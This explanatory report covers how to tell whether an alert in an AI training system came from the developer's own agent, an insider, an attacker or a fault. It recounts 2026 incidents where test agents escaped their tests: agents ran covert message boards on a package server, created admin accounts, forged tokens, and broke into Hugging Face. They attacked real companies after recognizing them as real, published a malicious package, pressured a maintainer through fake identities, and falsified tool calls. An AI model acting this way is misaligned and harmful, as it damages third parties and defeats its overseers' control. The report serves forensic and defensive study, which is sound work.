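# Telling an AI agent's misbehavior from an insider or an outside attack in AI training systems

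## How AI training systems work and who might be behind an alert

In computer security, attribution means working out who or what caused an observed action, and how certain that conclusion is. For most of the field's history, the possible causes were people, such as spies, criminals or disgruntled employees. At companies that develop artificial intelligence, the cause can now also be the software they are building. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line, that takes many steps on its own toward a task. Developers train and test agents by letting them run commands on real computers, and sometimes those commands reach systems that nobody intended them to reach. OpenAI has reported that in July 2026, agents it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

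When a security alarm goes off inside a training system, someone has to decide whether to stop a program or call the police. That decision depends on who or what caused the alarm, which can't be determined without some idea of what the computers normally do.

### One episode, from task to reward

Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Each attempt, called an episode, takes place in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the agent's code away from other systems.

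*Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the service that supplies sandboxes for training coding agents at Amazon, in enough detail to follow an episode from start to finish. Suppose the task is to repair a bug. The task comes with a description of the bug, a copy of the code at a fixed point in its history, some tests, and an image, which is a packaged copy of the operating system and software that the code needs. A worker program picks up the task and requests a sandbox made from the image. It passes the description to the model, which runs on other machines, and the model answers with text that includes a tool call, which is a request to run a command or edit a file. The worker sends the command to a small program inside the sandbox. That program runs it and returns the output, which the model reads before producing its next tool call. This exchange can go on for many turns.

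When the agent stops, the training software extracts its changes and applies them in a second sandbox made from the same image. The tests run there, and their result becomes the reward. The system then deletes both sandboxes and sends the reward to the software that updates the model.

The transcript remains as the stored record of the agent's reasoning, tool calls and their results in that episode. The model produces only text, which other programs turn into actions, so the reason for an action and its effects are recorded in different places. For example, a transcript may contain a command to run a script, while only the firewall records the address that the script contacted.

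### The services around the sandbox

An episode depends on several shared systems. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the ones used at DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Every request for a sandbox goes first to an identity service, which checks whether the caller may make it. A placement service then picks a lightly loaded machine, and a program on that machine creates the sandbox and applies its network rules. Sandboxes install software from package mirrors, which are internal copies of public software libraries, and the rules can allow one mirror while blocking another. The whole cluster shares the storage that holds images. When the load on DeepSeek's own machines passes 80 percent, some requests go to cloud machines, so an episode may leave part of its trail in a cloud account.

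Each of these parts can produce telemetry, the automatic records of network traffic, logins, processes and cloud requests that security teams search.

| Part of the system | Its job | What its telemetry can show |
|---|---|---|
| Job scheduler and placement service | Start training jobs and assign sandboxes to machines | Who launched a job, and which machine held which sandbox at what time |
| Sandbox | Run the agent's commands | Processes, file changes, incoming requests |
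| Package mirror | Supply software without internet access | The login and network address behind each download |
| Shared storage | Hold images, data and model files | Which account read or wrote a file |
| Cloud accounts | Provide machines and permissions | Which identity asked for what change |
| Firewall or network gateway | Pass or block traffic | Source, destination, time and volume |

The word "can" appears in the last column because a company may not have the necessary logs or monitoring. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that Amazon's service has no request logs for its sandboxes, so their past use is hard to reconstruct. After its own incident, OpenAI set out to establish a common minimum of monitoring across its research environments, covering identity, networking and the control plane (the services that create and manage machines). The effort implies that OpenAI did not already have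 all of this monitoring in place.

### An alert at 3 a.m.

In a hypothetical case, a firewall raises an alert at 3 a.m. because a training server has opened a connection to a public internet address that nobody on the security team recognizes and has sent it a few megabytes of data. This could have at least four quite different explanations.

The first candidate is the organization's own agent, one that it is training, testing or using. For example, a task might refer to a file that the sandbox cannot reach. The agent might then look for another way to get the file, find a route out through a shared service, and upload some data to an outside site along the way. Broken tasks like this are hard to avoid. OpenAI concedes that at the scale of its training runs it cannot ensure that every problem can be solved by the intended means. Training can also reward the wrong response to a broken task.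 One OpenAI agent had to publish a post with a specified time, through an interface that had no way to set the time. It gained administrator rights in its environment, used them to change the time, and received the reward. OpenAI found that this kind of out-of-bounds probing became more frequent over part of a training run.

An insider, a person who misuses access that an organization gave them, could produce the same alert. For example, a researcher with permission to launch jobs could start one that resembles a routine test but copies unreleased results to a private server. The launch would look normal because launching jobs is part of the researcher's daily work.

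An outside attacker is a person or group without authorized access, working by hand or through software. An attacker with a researcher's password could start the same job while the researcher is asleep, and the scheduler would record it under the researcher's name. An attacker could also hijack an agent without logging in, by planting instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads.

Finally, there may be no culprit. Yan and colleagues ran a live check on six of Amazon's sandboxes that were labeled to deny outbound access, and all six reached the internet. The label alone did nothing, because only a patched version of the software that creates sandboxes installed the block. If a sandbox like that ran an automatic update check, the firewall would record a training server contacting a strange address at 3 a.m. Some faults are easier to catch early. *LEGO-RL* (2026) describes another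 system for training coding agents, whose setup stage stops at once if a task's software fails to install, so that a broken environment is not mistaken for a model failure.

More than one of these explanations can be true at once. A missing network block is an ordinary fault, but if an agent finds the gap and uses it, the agent's behavior is also part of the explanation. Misbehavior can also be hard to tell from an accident. Huang and colleagues report that an agent running a plain text search from the top of the file system reached a special system file and triggered a bug that crashed the kernel, the core of the operating system. A crash like that could look like sabotage to whoever was on call, even though the agent was only searching for text.

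People tend to suspect familiar causes first. *Let It Flow* (2025), a report by the team that trained an agent model called ROME, describes a real alert much like the invented one. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged traffic from the team's training servers, some of it resembling cryptocurrency mining. The team initially suspected misconfigured network controls or an outside compromise. The traffic came from the model being trained, though no one had instructed it to do any of this.

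### Account, chooser and responsibility

"Who did it?" combines at least three questions: which account performed the action, who or what chose it, and who has to answer for it and put it right.

Herbert Lin drew a similar distinction in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, separating attribution to a machine, to the person who pressed the keys, and to the party ultimately responsible. He argued that the right target depends on what the decision-maker wants to do. Lin imagines an office worker, Bill, whose spreadsheet has vanished. Network records show that his supervisor Susan's computer deleted it the evening before, but Susan denies doing it. She may be lying, she may have forgotten, someone may have tricked her, or someone else may have been using her identity. The network records are consistent with all of these explanations.

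Lin's middle category assumes a human at the keyboard. In a training system, the operator may instead be a language model, or there may be no operator if the cause is a fault. Lin also notes that attribution does not usually cover errant behavior without foul play. An agent that breaks rules to get a better test score is hard to classify as either foul play or simple malfunction, because its action is not a hardware accident, but there may be no person who intended harm.

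In the 3 a.m. case, the account might well be the same under all four explanations. Training jobs commonly run under a service account, a login used by software rather than a named person. The agent's script would use it, and so would the insider's job, the intruder's copy of that job, and the stray update check. Investigators still need to find the account, but here that would not show who or what chose the action.

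Who is responsible for an incident is a separate question from whose permissions were used and who chose the action. In December 2025, a cost-tracking service at Amazon's cloud division failed in one region. According to Gizmodo, which summarized reporting by the Financial Times, Amazon employees said that the company's AI coding assistant, Kiro, had decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but it was working with an engineer who had broader permissions. Amazon called the reporting inaccurate and blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role, which it said could have caused the same trouble with any tool or with manual work. Separating the three questions resolves much of this dispute. The permissions came from a role that people had set up. If the employees are right, the choice to delete came from Kiro.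 Amazon's reply is mainly about responsibility, so both it and the employees' account can be correct.

No one can discipline a model or take it to court, so responsibility for an action by an organization's own agent falls on the people or organizations that wrote an impossible task, left a gap in the network, or decided to run the test. Establishing that the AI did it identifies only what chose the action.

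### Why training systems make the question hard

Programs in a training system routinely download source code, compile it and start new services at night, activity that would deserve attention on an office network. Amazon's sandboxes run model-written code as root, the most powerful user account within the sandbox, and share the host machine's kernel with other workloads. Attack code can also be legitimate, because some tasks teach or test security skills. Huang and colleagues describe a security task in which commands meant for a separate target machine ran inside the agent's own container and crashed its kernel.

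Good isolation helps investigators as well as defenders because it reduces the number of possible causes of an alert. The system in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) runs part of its workload in microVMs, small virtual machines that do not share a kernel with their neighbors. In *LEGO-RL*, a companion process that the agent cannot modify controls each sandbox's network restrictions. If those restrictions changed during an episode, the agent would be unlikely to have changed them unless it had first broken out of the sandbox.

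The number of sandboxes also makes an alert hard to trace. Amazon created 3.13 million sandboxes for 122 training runs in two weeks of October 2026. One unit of DeepSeek's platform serves about three million a day, with a peak of roughly 380,000 at once, and a single machine can hold 3,200 of the lighter kind. Knowing which server an alert came from therefore narrows the search only to perhaps a few thousand episodes. Half of DeepSeek's container sandboxes last less than about 17 minutes, so the relevant one may be gone before an analyst logs in. At three million sandboxes a day, behavior that occurs in one sandbox in a million occurs about three times a day. Related episodes can also spread the evidence across many sandboxes. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the OpenAI incident involved about 1,200 agents in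 separate sandboxes.

Developers sometimes switch safeguards off on purpose. OpenAI tested a model without the classifiers that block dangerous requests in its products, because it wanted to measure the most the model could do in a cyberattack and a filtered model would have scored misleadingly low. As a result, the agents most likely to attempt an intrusion run without a layer that would have stopped or flagged them. Many of OpenAI's research workloads also shared a single login for the package server, so nobody could tell agents apart by the login alone.

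Existing threat-intelligence frameworks assume a human attacker with motives and a schedule, as *Signals in the Noise* (2026) points out. Activity at three in the morning suggests a person in a distant time zone, or one who hopes the office is empty, but it reveals little about an agent in a training run that never stops. Even human insiders and outsiders are hard to tell apart. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026), on the use of AI agents in cybersecurity, notes that malicious insiders and outsiders on stolen accounts both work through legitimate access and look like normal activity, and that detection systems produce far more false positives than analysts can review. A developer's own AI agent also has legitimate access, which adds a third possible source of such activity.

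### What a wrong answer costs

If responders mistake their own agent for an outside attacker, they change passwords and search for an intruder while the training run continues. If the misbehaving episodes earned reward, each update makes the behavior more likely. Other people also act on the error. In the OpenAI case, at least a week passed between the first problematic behavior and the company's realization that its own models were the source, The Decoder reported, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. If responders mistake the agent for an insider, someone may be suspended or interviewed by police over commands that a model wrote.

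The reverse mistake is to blame the model for something a person did. The team stops the run, repairs the task, perhaps retrains the model, and closes the case, while the insider still has a badge or the attacker still has a working login. If the few megabytes sent at 3 a.m. contained credentials, the thief can use them to steal more without making a connection that would trigger an alert. If a model was copied, the team can't get the copy back.

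Responders who mistake a fault for an attack can halt a lot of expensive work (Amazon's runs used up to 432 high-end processors at once), and after enough false alarms they start to dismiss alerts without checking them. If they mistake an attack for a fault, they close the gap in the network but leave whoever used it free to look for another.

Which of these errors is worst depends on what the server could reach. On a machine with access to the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), missing a human thief is probably the worst. In a well-sealed sandbox with nothing worth stealing, missing the agent may be more serious, because the habit it learned there stays with the model in every later test and product.

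## The 2026 break-ins by AI developers' own test agents

Between July 21 and August 6, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed or confirmed that AI agents under test had acted against real computers or people outside the test. OpenAI's case is the largest and best documented. For about a week in July, Hugging Face knew that someone had broken in but not who it was. During that week, OpenAI was aware that its agents had been misbehaving, but it had not yet learned how far they had gone.

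### What OpenAI saw before the break-in

Many of OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet access. Agents in them installed software through OpenAI's package mirror, Artifactory, which could reach the internet. Agents that lacked a file for their task began leaving notes on this server for other agents to find. OpenAI dates the first request to May 12. By May 26, agents had also found a way to make the server fetch other things from the internet for them.

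Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board and also saw some of the forbidden internet access. Attribution was not a problem because the team had seen an agent at work. OpenAI's account does not mention any response.

On the same day, May 26, OpenAI agents in an unrelated research workload acted without permission on Hugging Face's platform. They used login tokens that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and wrote files to the platform. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this activity to the July break-in at Hugging Face, which came more than six weeks later.

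On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to find which machines and services answer. Intruders do this to map a network, so security tools are set to detect it. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, an evaluation that tests whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. They also found that agents were using Artifactory both to exchange messages and to get into the rest of the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

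OpenAI gives no reason for that advice. People would generally expect an agent taking a hacking test to scan a network, so tracing the alert to ExploitGym may have seemed to explain it.

The agents kept using Artifactory so heavily that it went down late on July 4. Responders investigating the outage on July 5 found an unauthorized user account and added software that could run commands on the server. Whoever had done this had administrator-level control. OpenAI took the server offline, kept a copy of its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and replaced the server with a rebuilt version. It also stopped giving new research workloads the shared login that agents had used. These measures suggest that responders thought the threat came from agents. As a side effect, the measures erased the message board.

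Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7. A few minutes after midnight UTC on July 8, agents were on the internet again, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

### What Hugging Face saw

On Saturday, July 11, agents first ran their own commands on one of Hugging Face's production servers. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level access across several clusters, and they eventually ran code on 41 servers. They also downloaded four private code repositories. They worked partly from a sandbox that a customer had rented from Modal, a cloud company, so the evidence did not point directly to OpenAI.

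Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes an intrusion run entirely by an autonomous agent system, which carried out many thousands of actions across many short-lived sandboxes. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events. It was using a language model to separate real signals from daily noise in its security telemetry, and a correlation among several of those signals exposed the break-in. The company cut off the intruder's access on July 13, reported the incident to law enforcement, and hired outside forensic specialists.

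Hugging Face could tell which accounts the intruder had used and had a good idea that an AI model had chosen the actions, but it did not know which model it was or who was responsible for it. The disclosure considers two possibilities, a commercial model that someone had tricked into ignoring its safety rules or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without such rules. Both assume that a person wanted to attack Hugging Face. The disclosure does not consider that an AI company's own test might have been running on someone else's servers without its operators' knowledge. Few investigators would have considered this before July 2026.

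The security writer Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes from a detailed timeline that Hugging Face published in late July. While working to stop the intrusion, the company's staff had recovered some of the agents' own logs from the rented sandbox, evidence that victims rarely get. The staff matched these logs against records from Hugging Face's servers and reconstructed about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. The count begins two days before the first break-in because it includes the agents' actions at their staging point as well as those against Hugging Face.

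### How the two investigations met

Soon after the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether its own data had been affected. OpenAI's report dates this to July 17. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) puts it a day earlier, based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. Twelve days before making contact, OpenAI's staff had found an administrator-level compromise on a server that its agents used, and Hugging Face was now describing an attack by a swarm of agents in short-lived sandboxes. Anyone who had known both facts would have had reason to check for a connection.

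On Sunday, July 19, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual requests to the identity system, which controls what each account may do. The requests involved roles belonging to Artifactory. Responders linked them to the ExploitGym evaluation, which they began stopping about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents had read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's cloud, including credentials for the monitoring tool.

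This activity was directed at OpenAI's own systems, and the company says the activity played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Nothing in the alert indicated that attack, but the investigation uncovered an earlier ExploitGym run that had left a file in public storage at another company, which OpenAI calls only Organization 1. The file led to a single customer account there, which agents had been using as a staging area for stolen data and tools. Responders found credentials for Hugging Face among the files preserved from that account.

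On July 20, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace those credentials so that the old ones would stop working. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while responding to its own break-in. It added that it had come across the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same account at Organization 1 in its investigation.

Each of these indicators, taken alone, has an innocent or at least a different explanation:

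| Indicator | What OpenAI had | What Hugging Face had | What else could explain the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two credentials | Copies in the staging account | A record that an intruder had taken them | Two unrelated intruders obtained the same credentials |
| A server's hostname | The server itself, which agents had taken over | The name, in the evidence from its break-in | An outside attacker used OpenAI's server as a relay |
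| The account at Organization 1 | Evidence that agents stored files there | The same account, in the evidence from its break-in | Several intruders shared an account whose login had leaked |

The alternatives in the last column are less persuasive together than separately. Leaked credentials do circulate, and agents had found the login for the Organization 1 account in a public archive. But two unrelated parties would be unlikely to use the same stolen credentials, the same staging account and a connection to the same server inside OpenAI.

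The three indicators show only that both companies were dealing with the same actor. They would look the same if a human attacker had broken into OpenAI, taken over Artifactory and gone on to Hugging Face. Only OpenAI had the evidence to rule this out, because its responders had already tied the activity on their side to particular evaluation runs. Since the indicators matched, that attribution also applied to the activity at Hugging Face. Hugging Face could not have reached this conclusion from its own logs, however good they were. Without Hugging Face's answer, OpenAI would have had some stolen credentials and no known theft to connect them with.

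The next day OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible and wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. That is true of the activity on OpenAI's own systems, but Willison points out that OpenAI learned it was behind the Hugging Face break-in only when it heard that the credentials it wanted revoked were already invalid.

### Why the June alert did not stop the agents

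The dates suggest that OpenAI failed in June mainly by not escalating the alert. By June 27 its responders had traced the alert to the right evaluation and knew about the message board and the route into the network. That was two weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face and more than three weeks before OpenAI connected the two cases. More work on attribution would not have changed the advice to let the run continue, because that advice was not based on a mistake about who was responsible.

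According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know that the message board existed or understand why communication between agents mattered, although a team had seen the board in late May and responders had identified it again in June. The leaders allowed evaluations to resume on July 7 without this information. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response, and attributes the failure to weaknesses in how the company escalated them. The technical report published the same day says only that the signals "could have" done so. OpenAI has since tightened its rules on who must respond to such signals and who can stop a run.

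The June attribution was correct but incomplete. On June 26, the day before the port-sweep alert, agents had gained administrator rights on Artifactory and created two administrator accounts. The June responders do not seem to have found this, since OpenAI says it discovered the unauthorized access on July 5. Once they knew which evaluation had caused the noise, they may have stopped looking for what else its agents had done. If they had found the administrator-level compromise in June, it would have been much harder to advise that the run could continue.

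It is also unclear how much stopping that run would have achieved. The break-in came from evaluation runs that started on or after July 7, and the agents in them used flaws that the July repairs had not covered. The model mainly responsible had been in training while the earlier message board was available. To prevent the intrusion, someone would have had to show the June findings to people with the authority to suspend all tests of this kind, and persuade them to do it.

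The events of mid-July were closer to a failure of attribution. When Hugging Face described its unknown attacker on July 16, OpenAI had records that could have identified it, but nobody there made the connection for four days. One failure probably contributed to the other, because people who have never heard of the message board have little reason to suspect their own agents when another company reports a swarm.

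Weekend timing may have played a part. June 27 was a Saturday, and the alerts of July 5, on a holiday weekend, and July 19 both came on Sundays. OpenAI does not mention the timing. Hugging Face, whose break-in also ran over a weekend, has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

### How many agents took part, and who checked

The best figures for the scale of the incident come from an outside investigation by Greenblatt, of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, and Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. The investigators found that about 1,200 of them used the message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 percent of the agents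 involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which was already available to the public.

Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined in. A search for one rogue episode would therefore have misled investigators. Different agents also developed different parts of the attack. One found working Hugging Face logins on July 10 and posted them for the others. Early the next day, the same agent got Hugging Face's servers to disclose private data, and hundreds of agents took up the method after another agent reproduced it. A different agent was the first to run commands on the servers. An investigator who read only one of these agents' transcripts would have found only part of the cause.

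In July both companies said that the agents were trying to steal answers to the test. Greenblatt and the METR staff also revised this motive, concluding that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. Many already had a valid answer, but they believed that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject an answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have raised anyone's score, and looking for who gained from it would not have identified the culprit. The first public accounts named the right culprit but got the motive partly wrong.

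The investigation had considerable limits, which its report describes frankly:

- The three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises, spread over three visits. OpenAI set the period they could examine, June 26 to July 13, which leaves out both the first message boards and the compromise that led to the July 19 alert.
- OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board. The investigators estimate that these cover a little over 90 percent of the relevant agents' activity on the board. Some transcripts contain tool calls that the agents had falsified.
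- They could not put questions to the research model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI had withdrawn it from use.
- They had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which made errors that went unnoticed for some time. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the incident, and the investigators could not exclude the possibility that it misled them.
- OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators state that, except where they note it, nothing removed was important to their conclusions.

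None of this casts much doubt on who was responsible, because the transcripts, the message board and Hugging Face's logs are consistent. OpenAI's own conduct is less certain, because the investigators' remit did not cover how the company detected and handled the incident, even for dates within their period. The account of the June 27 advice and of what the leaders knew on July 5 therefore comes only from OpenAI. The company had little reason to invent such unflattering details, but it may have left others out.

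### Anthropic's search through old transcripts

Hugging Face had started with a known intrusion and looked for its source, whereas Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, searched its own test runs for intrusions. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the company's review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic began the review on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and stopped its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By July 24 it had found three break-ins across six runs. The earliest incidents dated from April.

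All three involved test environments from Irregular, a company that builds and runs such evaluations. In each test, Claude's task was to find a secret on another machine in a fictional network. Claude was also told that it had no internet access, but Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the setup. Claude did have access, and could reach the internet without breaking out of the test environment.

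In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to reach the fictional company and attacked the real one. It obtained credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In each run, the model recognized at some point that the system was real but continued.

In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package on PyPI, a public library of Python code. The intended target was a fictional company's computers, but 15 real systems downloaded and ran the package in the hour or so before PyPI's security systems removed it. One was a security company's scanner, which installs new packages to check them for malware. Claude collected the security company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems.

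In the last case, an unreleased research model could not reach its assigned target. It scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application. Later in the run, it concluded that the company was real, and it stopped.

When Anthropic published its post, it had reached two of the three victims, and neither had noticed the activity. It was still trying to contact the third. Anthropic also wrote, without qualification, that the affected organizations had not detected the activity, but it could not have known this about the company it had not yet spoken to.

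If the victims had noticed the break-ins, they would probably have drawn the wrong conclusions. Investigators often infer an attacker's interests from the choice of victim, but one of these companies was attacked because of a coincidence of names. It would have seen several intrusions, which look like the work of a determined enemy. An automatic scanner picked out the other, a security company, which might have asked who would want to attack a security company, although Claude did not know it existed.

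For Anthropic, by contrast, attribution was easy once someone reviewed the transcripts, which recorded what Claude had done and much of its reasoning. The review took a day to find evidence that had been in the files for up to three months. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month later, explains the delay. The company had built up its monitoring of agents used internally, but that monitoring largely missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. Anthropic generally ran automated checks on only a sample of the transcripts from those evaluations, after the fact.

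A search through a developer's transcripts can find only what its own agents did, so it cannot show whether an outside attacker or an insider used the same opening. Anthropic's post reports no sign of either, but the relevant evidence for that would be network and login records.

Anthropic also changed its view of what had gone wrong. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values, since Claude had been acting on false information about where it was. In August it still blamed operational security, but added that the models had explained away evidence that the systems were real and had been willing to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Anthropic did not dispute in either post that Claude chose the actions. It revised how much of the failure it attributed to the model and how much to the people who set up the test, and a transcript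 alone cannot settle that question.

### Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute

Meta's case appears to have had the same cause as Anthropic's. A Meta spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that a model had behaved much as other companies' models had in earlier incidents, and promised a full account once Meta had investigated. The Information reported that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it broke into an unnamed company and altered its internal systems, according to a Reuters report carried by Shepparton News. Irregular told Reuters that the cause was the problem with its test environment that Anthropic had disclosed, and that no model had escaped from a sandbox.

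Meta seems to have learned of the break-in from its contractor, Irregular. eSecurity Planet's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test* cites a Meta statement that Irregular had notified the company. These reports don't cover when the break-in happened or whether the victim noticed it. In August, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) released a letter asking Meta, among other things, when and how it first detected the activity and when it told the affected organizations.

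AISI, a government body that tests advanced models, caught its agents much faster. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), on the morning of July 28 its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. In most organizations, that alert would suggest an employee smuggling out files or an intruder covering their tracks. The people running the evaluation began reading the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines.

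AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to measure what they could do under realistic conditions, so they had not escaped. Its staff reviewed all 122 runs of the test and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious sequence, an agent invented several online identities and used them to press one of the project's maintainers to accept its code, but the maintainer refused. Someone judging by the names and messages would have had good reason to think they came from several people, or from one person with several accounts.

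AISI had some advantages over OpenAI. It was running far fewer agents, and the alert came a week after OpenAI's announcement, when any team testing models for hacking skills had reason to suspect its own models first. AISI also gave the alert to people who could read the transcripts and stop the test. But the behavior had begun on July 25, three days before the alert. AISI acknowledges that general security monitoring detected the behavior, and that a system built to monitor the evaluation live could have flagged or blocked it sooner.

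## Tracing an action to an account and a workload

When an alert goes off in a large training system, thousands of episodes may be running. One of their transcripts may explain what happened, but responders first have to find it. They do this by following records back from the alert to a machine, a sandbox, a job, an account and finally a person.

### From a network address to a person

An investigator would trace the 3 a.m. connection roughly like this:

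1. The firewall's record gives a source address, a port number and a time. The address usually identifies the server and not the sandbox, because sandboxes on one server commonly share its address for outside traffic.
2. The server may keep a translation log, which pairs each port with the sandbox that was using it. If it doesn't, the placement service's records at least show which sandboxes were on that server at 3 a.m.
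3. The scheduler's records connect the sandbox to a training job, and ideally to a single task and episode.
4. The identity service's records show which service account the job used and what that account could reach.
5. The record of the job's launch names the person who started it, or the automated process that did.

The trace can go wrong even when all these records exist. Network addresses are reused, so if sandboxes last only a few minutes, a clock that is five minutes off can lead the investigator to the wrong sandbox. The account name at the end of the trace may also be little help in identifying who acted. A training run can go on for weeks, with software restarting failed jobs under the name of whoever launched the first one, even if that person is asleep at the time.

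### The shared login at OpenAI

At OpenAI, research workloads shared a login to the package server, Artifactory, so tracing an action to that account did not show which agent was responsible. OpenAI had set this up deliberately. The login also let agents write files, so they built their first message board without having to break anything.

When agents used Artifactory as a relay to the internet, a firewall would record the request as coming from Artifactory. To find the sandbox that sent it, an investigator would have to check Artifactory's own log. The login recorded there would not help, so the investigator would have to use the address the request came from and its time. Even these would be reliable only if agents with administrator rights on the server had not altered the log.

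From June 26, Artifactory also had accounts that no person had created. On July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts made by models. An unfamiliar administrator account is a classic sign of a human intruder, so responders could easily have blamed one. They could check which credential had created each account, but the first two were created with an administrator token that an agent had obtained by starting from the shared login, which many workloads held.

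By July 19, some of the tokens were forged. A server signs the tokens it issues and later checks the signature, so anyone with the signing key can make tokens that pass the check. Agents in one evaluation found a key that earlier agents had left on the server and used it to make an administrator token, which Artifactory accepted. Once a key has leaked, a valid signature is no longer good evidence of who is using a token. If the server keeps a record of the tokens it issues, investigators can still identify a forged token because it would be missing from that record.

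OpenAI's account of its early July repairs does not mention replacing the shared login with individual ones. According to its timeline, agents queried part of the server's token service without logging in on July 8, and the next day the server issued anonymous tokens that were valid for a year. An anonymous log entry is even less informative than one under a shared login. OpenAI lists "insufficient attribution" of a model's network actions among the risks it had designed its network controls to address.

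Even so, responders traced the alerts of June 27 and July 19 to the ExploitGym evaluation. OpenAI does not explain how they did it, but tracing activity to an evaluation is much easier than tracing it to one agent. If ten evaluations are running, there are only ten candidates, and responders can stop the right evaluation without knowing which of its agents was responsible.

### What the other records have to supply

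Suppose 10,000 sandboxes share one login over a day, and an investigator wants to know which of them made a particular request. The login record leaves 10,000 candidates. Information theory measures this uncertainty in bits, where one bit halves the number of equally likely candidates. The investigator therefore needs about 13.3 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 10,000) from sources other than the login record.

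The table shows one way to get them, assuming the sandboxes were spread evenly over 125 machines, with 80 on each machine during the day.

| Record | What it establishes | Candidates left | Bits gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login | The request used the shared credential | 10,000 | 0 |
| Network address | It came from one particular machine | 80 | 7.0 |
| Time | 16 of that machine's sandboxes were running | 16 | 2.3 |
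| Job records | Four of those had a task that used the requested package | 4 | 2.0 |
| Process records | Only one ran a download command at that moment | 1 | 2.0 |

The address narrows the field more than all the other records combined, which is why relays make tracing so much harder. Without the address, 125 candidates would remain if the other records narrowed the field in the same proportions. A record can also be useless in a particular case. If all 16 running sandboxes had been working on the same task, the job records would not have narrowed the field at all.

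A good translation log could replace the last three steps, because it would directly connect the request to one sandbox. Giving each episode its own machine would have a similar effect. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, recommends single-use infrastructure where possible. The stated purpose of this recommendation is to prevent agents from coordinating without permission, but following it would also make an address much better evidence.

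### A separate credential for every episode

The most direct remedy is to give each episode its own login. One line in the server's log then supplies all 13.3 bits, as long as the developer keeps the list matching logins to episodes even after deleting the sandboxes.

Separate credentials also reveal when one has been copied. If a credential issued to a sandbox on one machine appears in a request from another machine, someone or something has moved it. A shared login wouldn't show this mismatch, because it is normally used from many machines.

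These credentials should expire when the episode does. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, describes a design in which each new agent receives an identity that names the program that created it and the task it is working on. The association imagines 100 agents that each finish a task in two minutes but hold tokens that last for 15. Over 1,000 rounds a day, it calculates, stolen tokens would remain usable for a total of 21,666 hours after the work had ended. Only 720 two-minute rounds fit into a day if they run one after another, but those would still leave 15,600 hours. The leftover time also makes attribution harder, because an investigator who finds a token in use after its episode has ended knows that the original agent is gone, but not who is using the token.

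The design relies on SPIFFE, a framework for giving programs cryptographic identities. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes SPIFFE as one of the technologies for identifying agents. In a typical setup, a trusted program on each machine checks facts about the software asking for an identity, such as which container it runs in. If these match an entry on a list of approved workloads, the program issues a certificate that soon expires. The software therefore needs no stored password that an agent could find in a file.

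SPIFFE does not automatically identify an episode. A developer could give every sandbox the same SPIFFE identity, which would recreate OpenAI's problem despite the better cryptography. The identities are also only as reliable as the machines that issue them. On July 19, OpenAI's agents gained full control of one of the machines that ran Artifactory. An agent with that much control could probably obtain the identity of any workload assigned to that machine.

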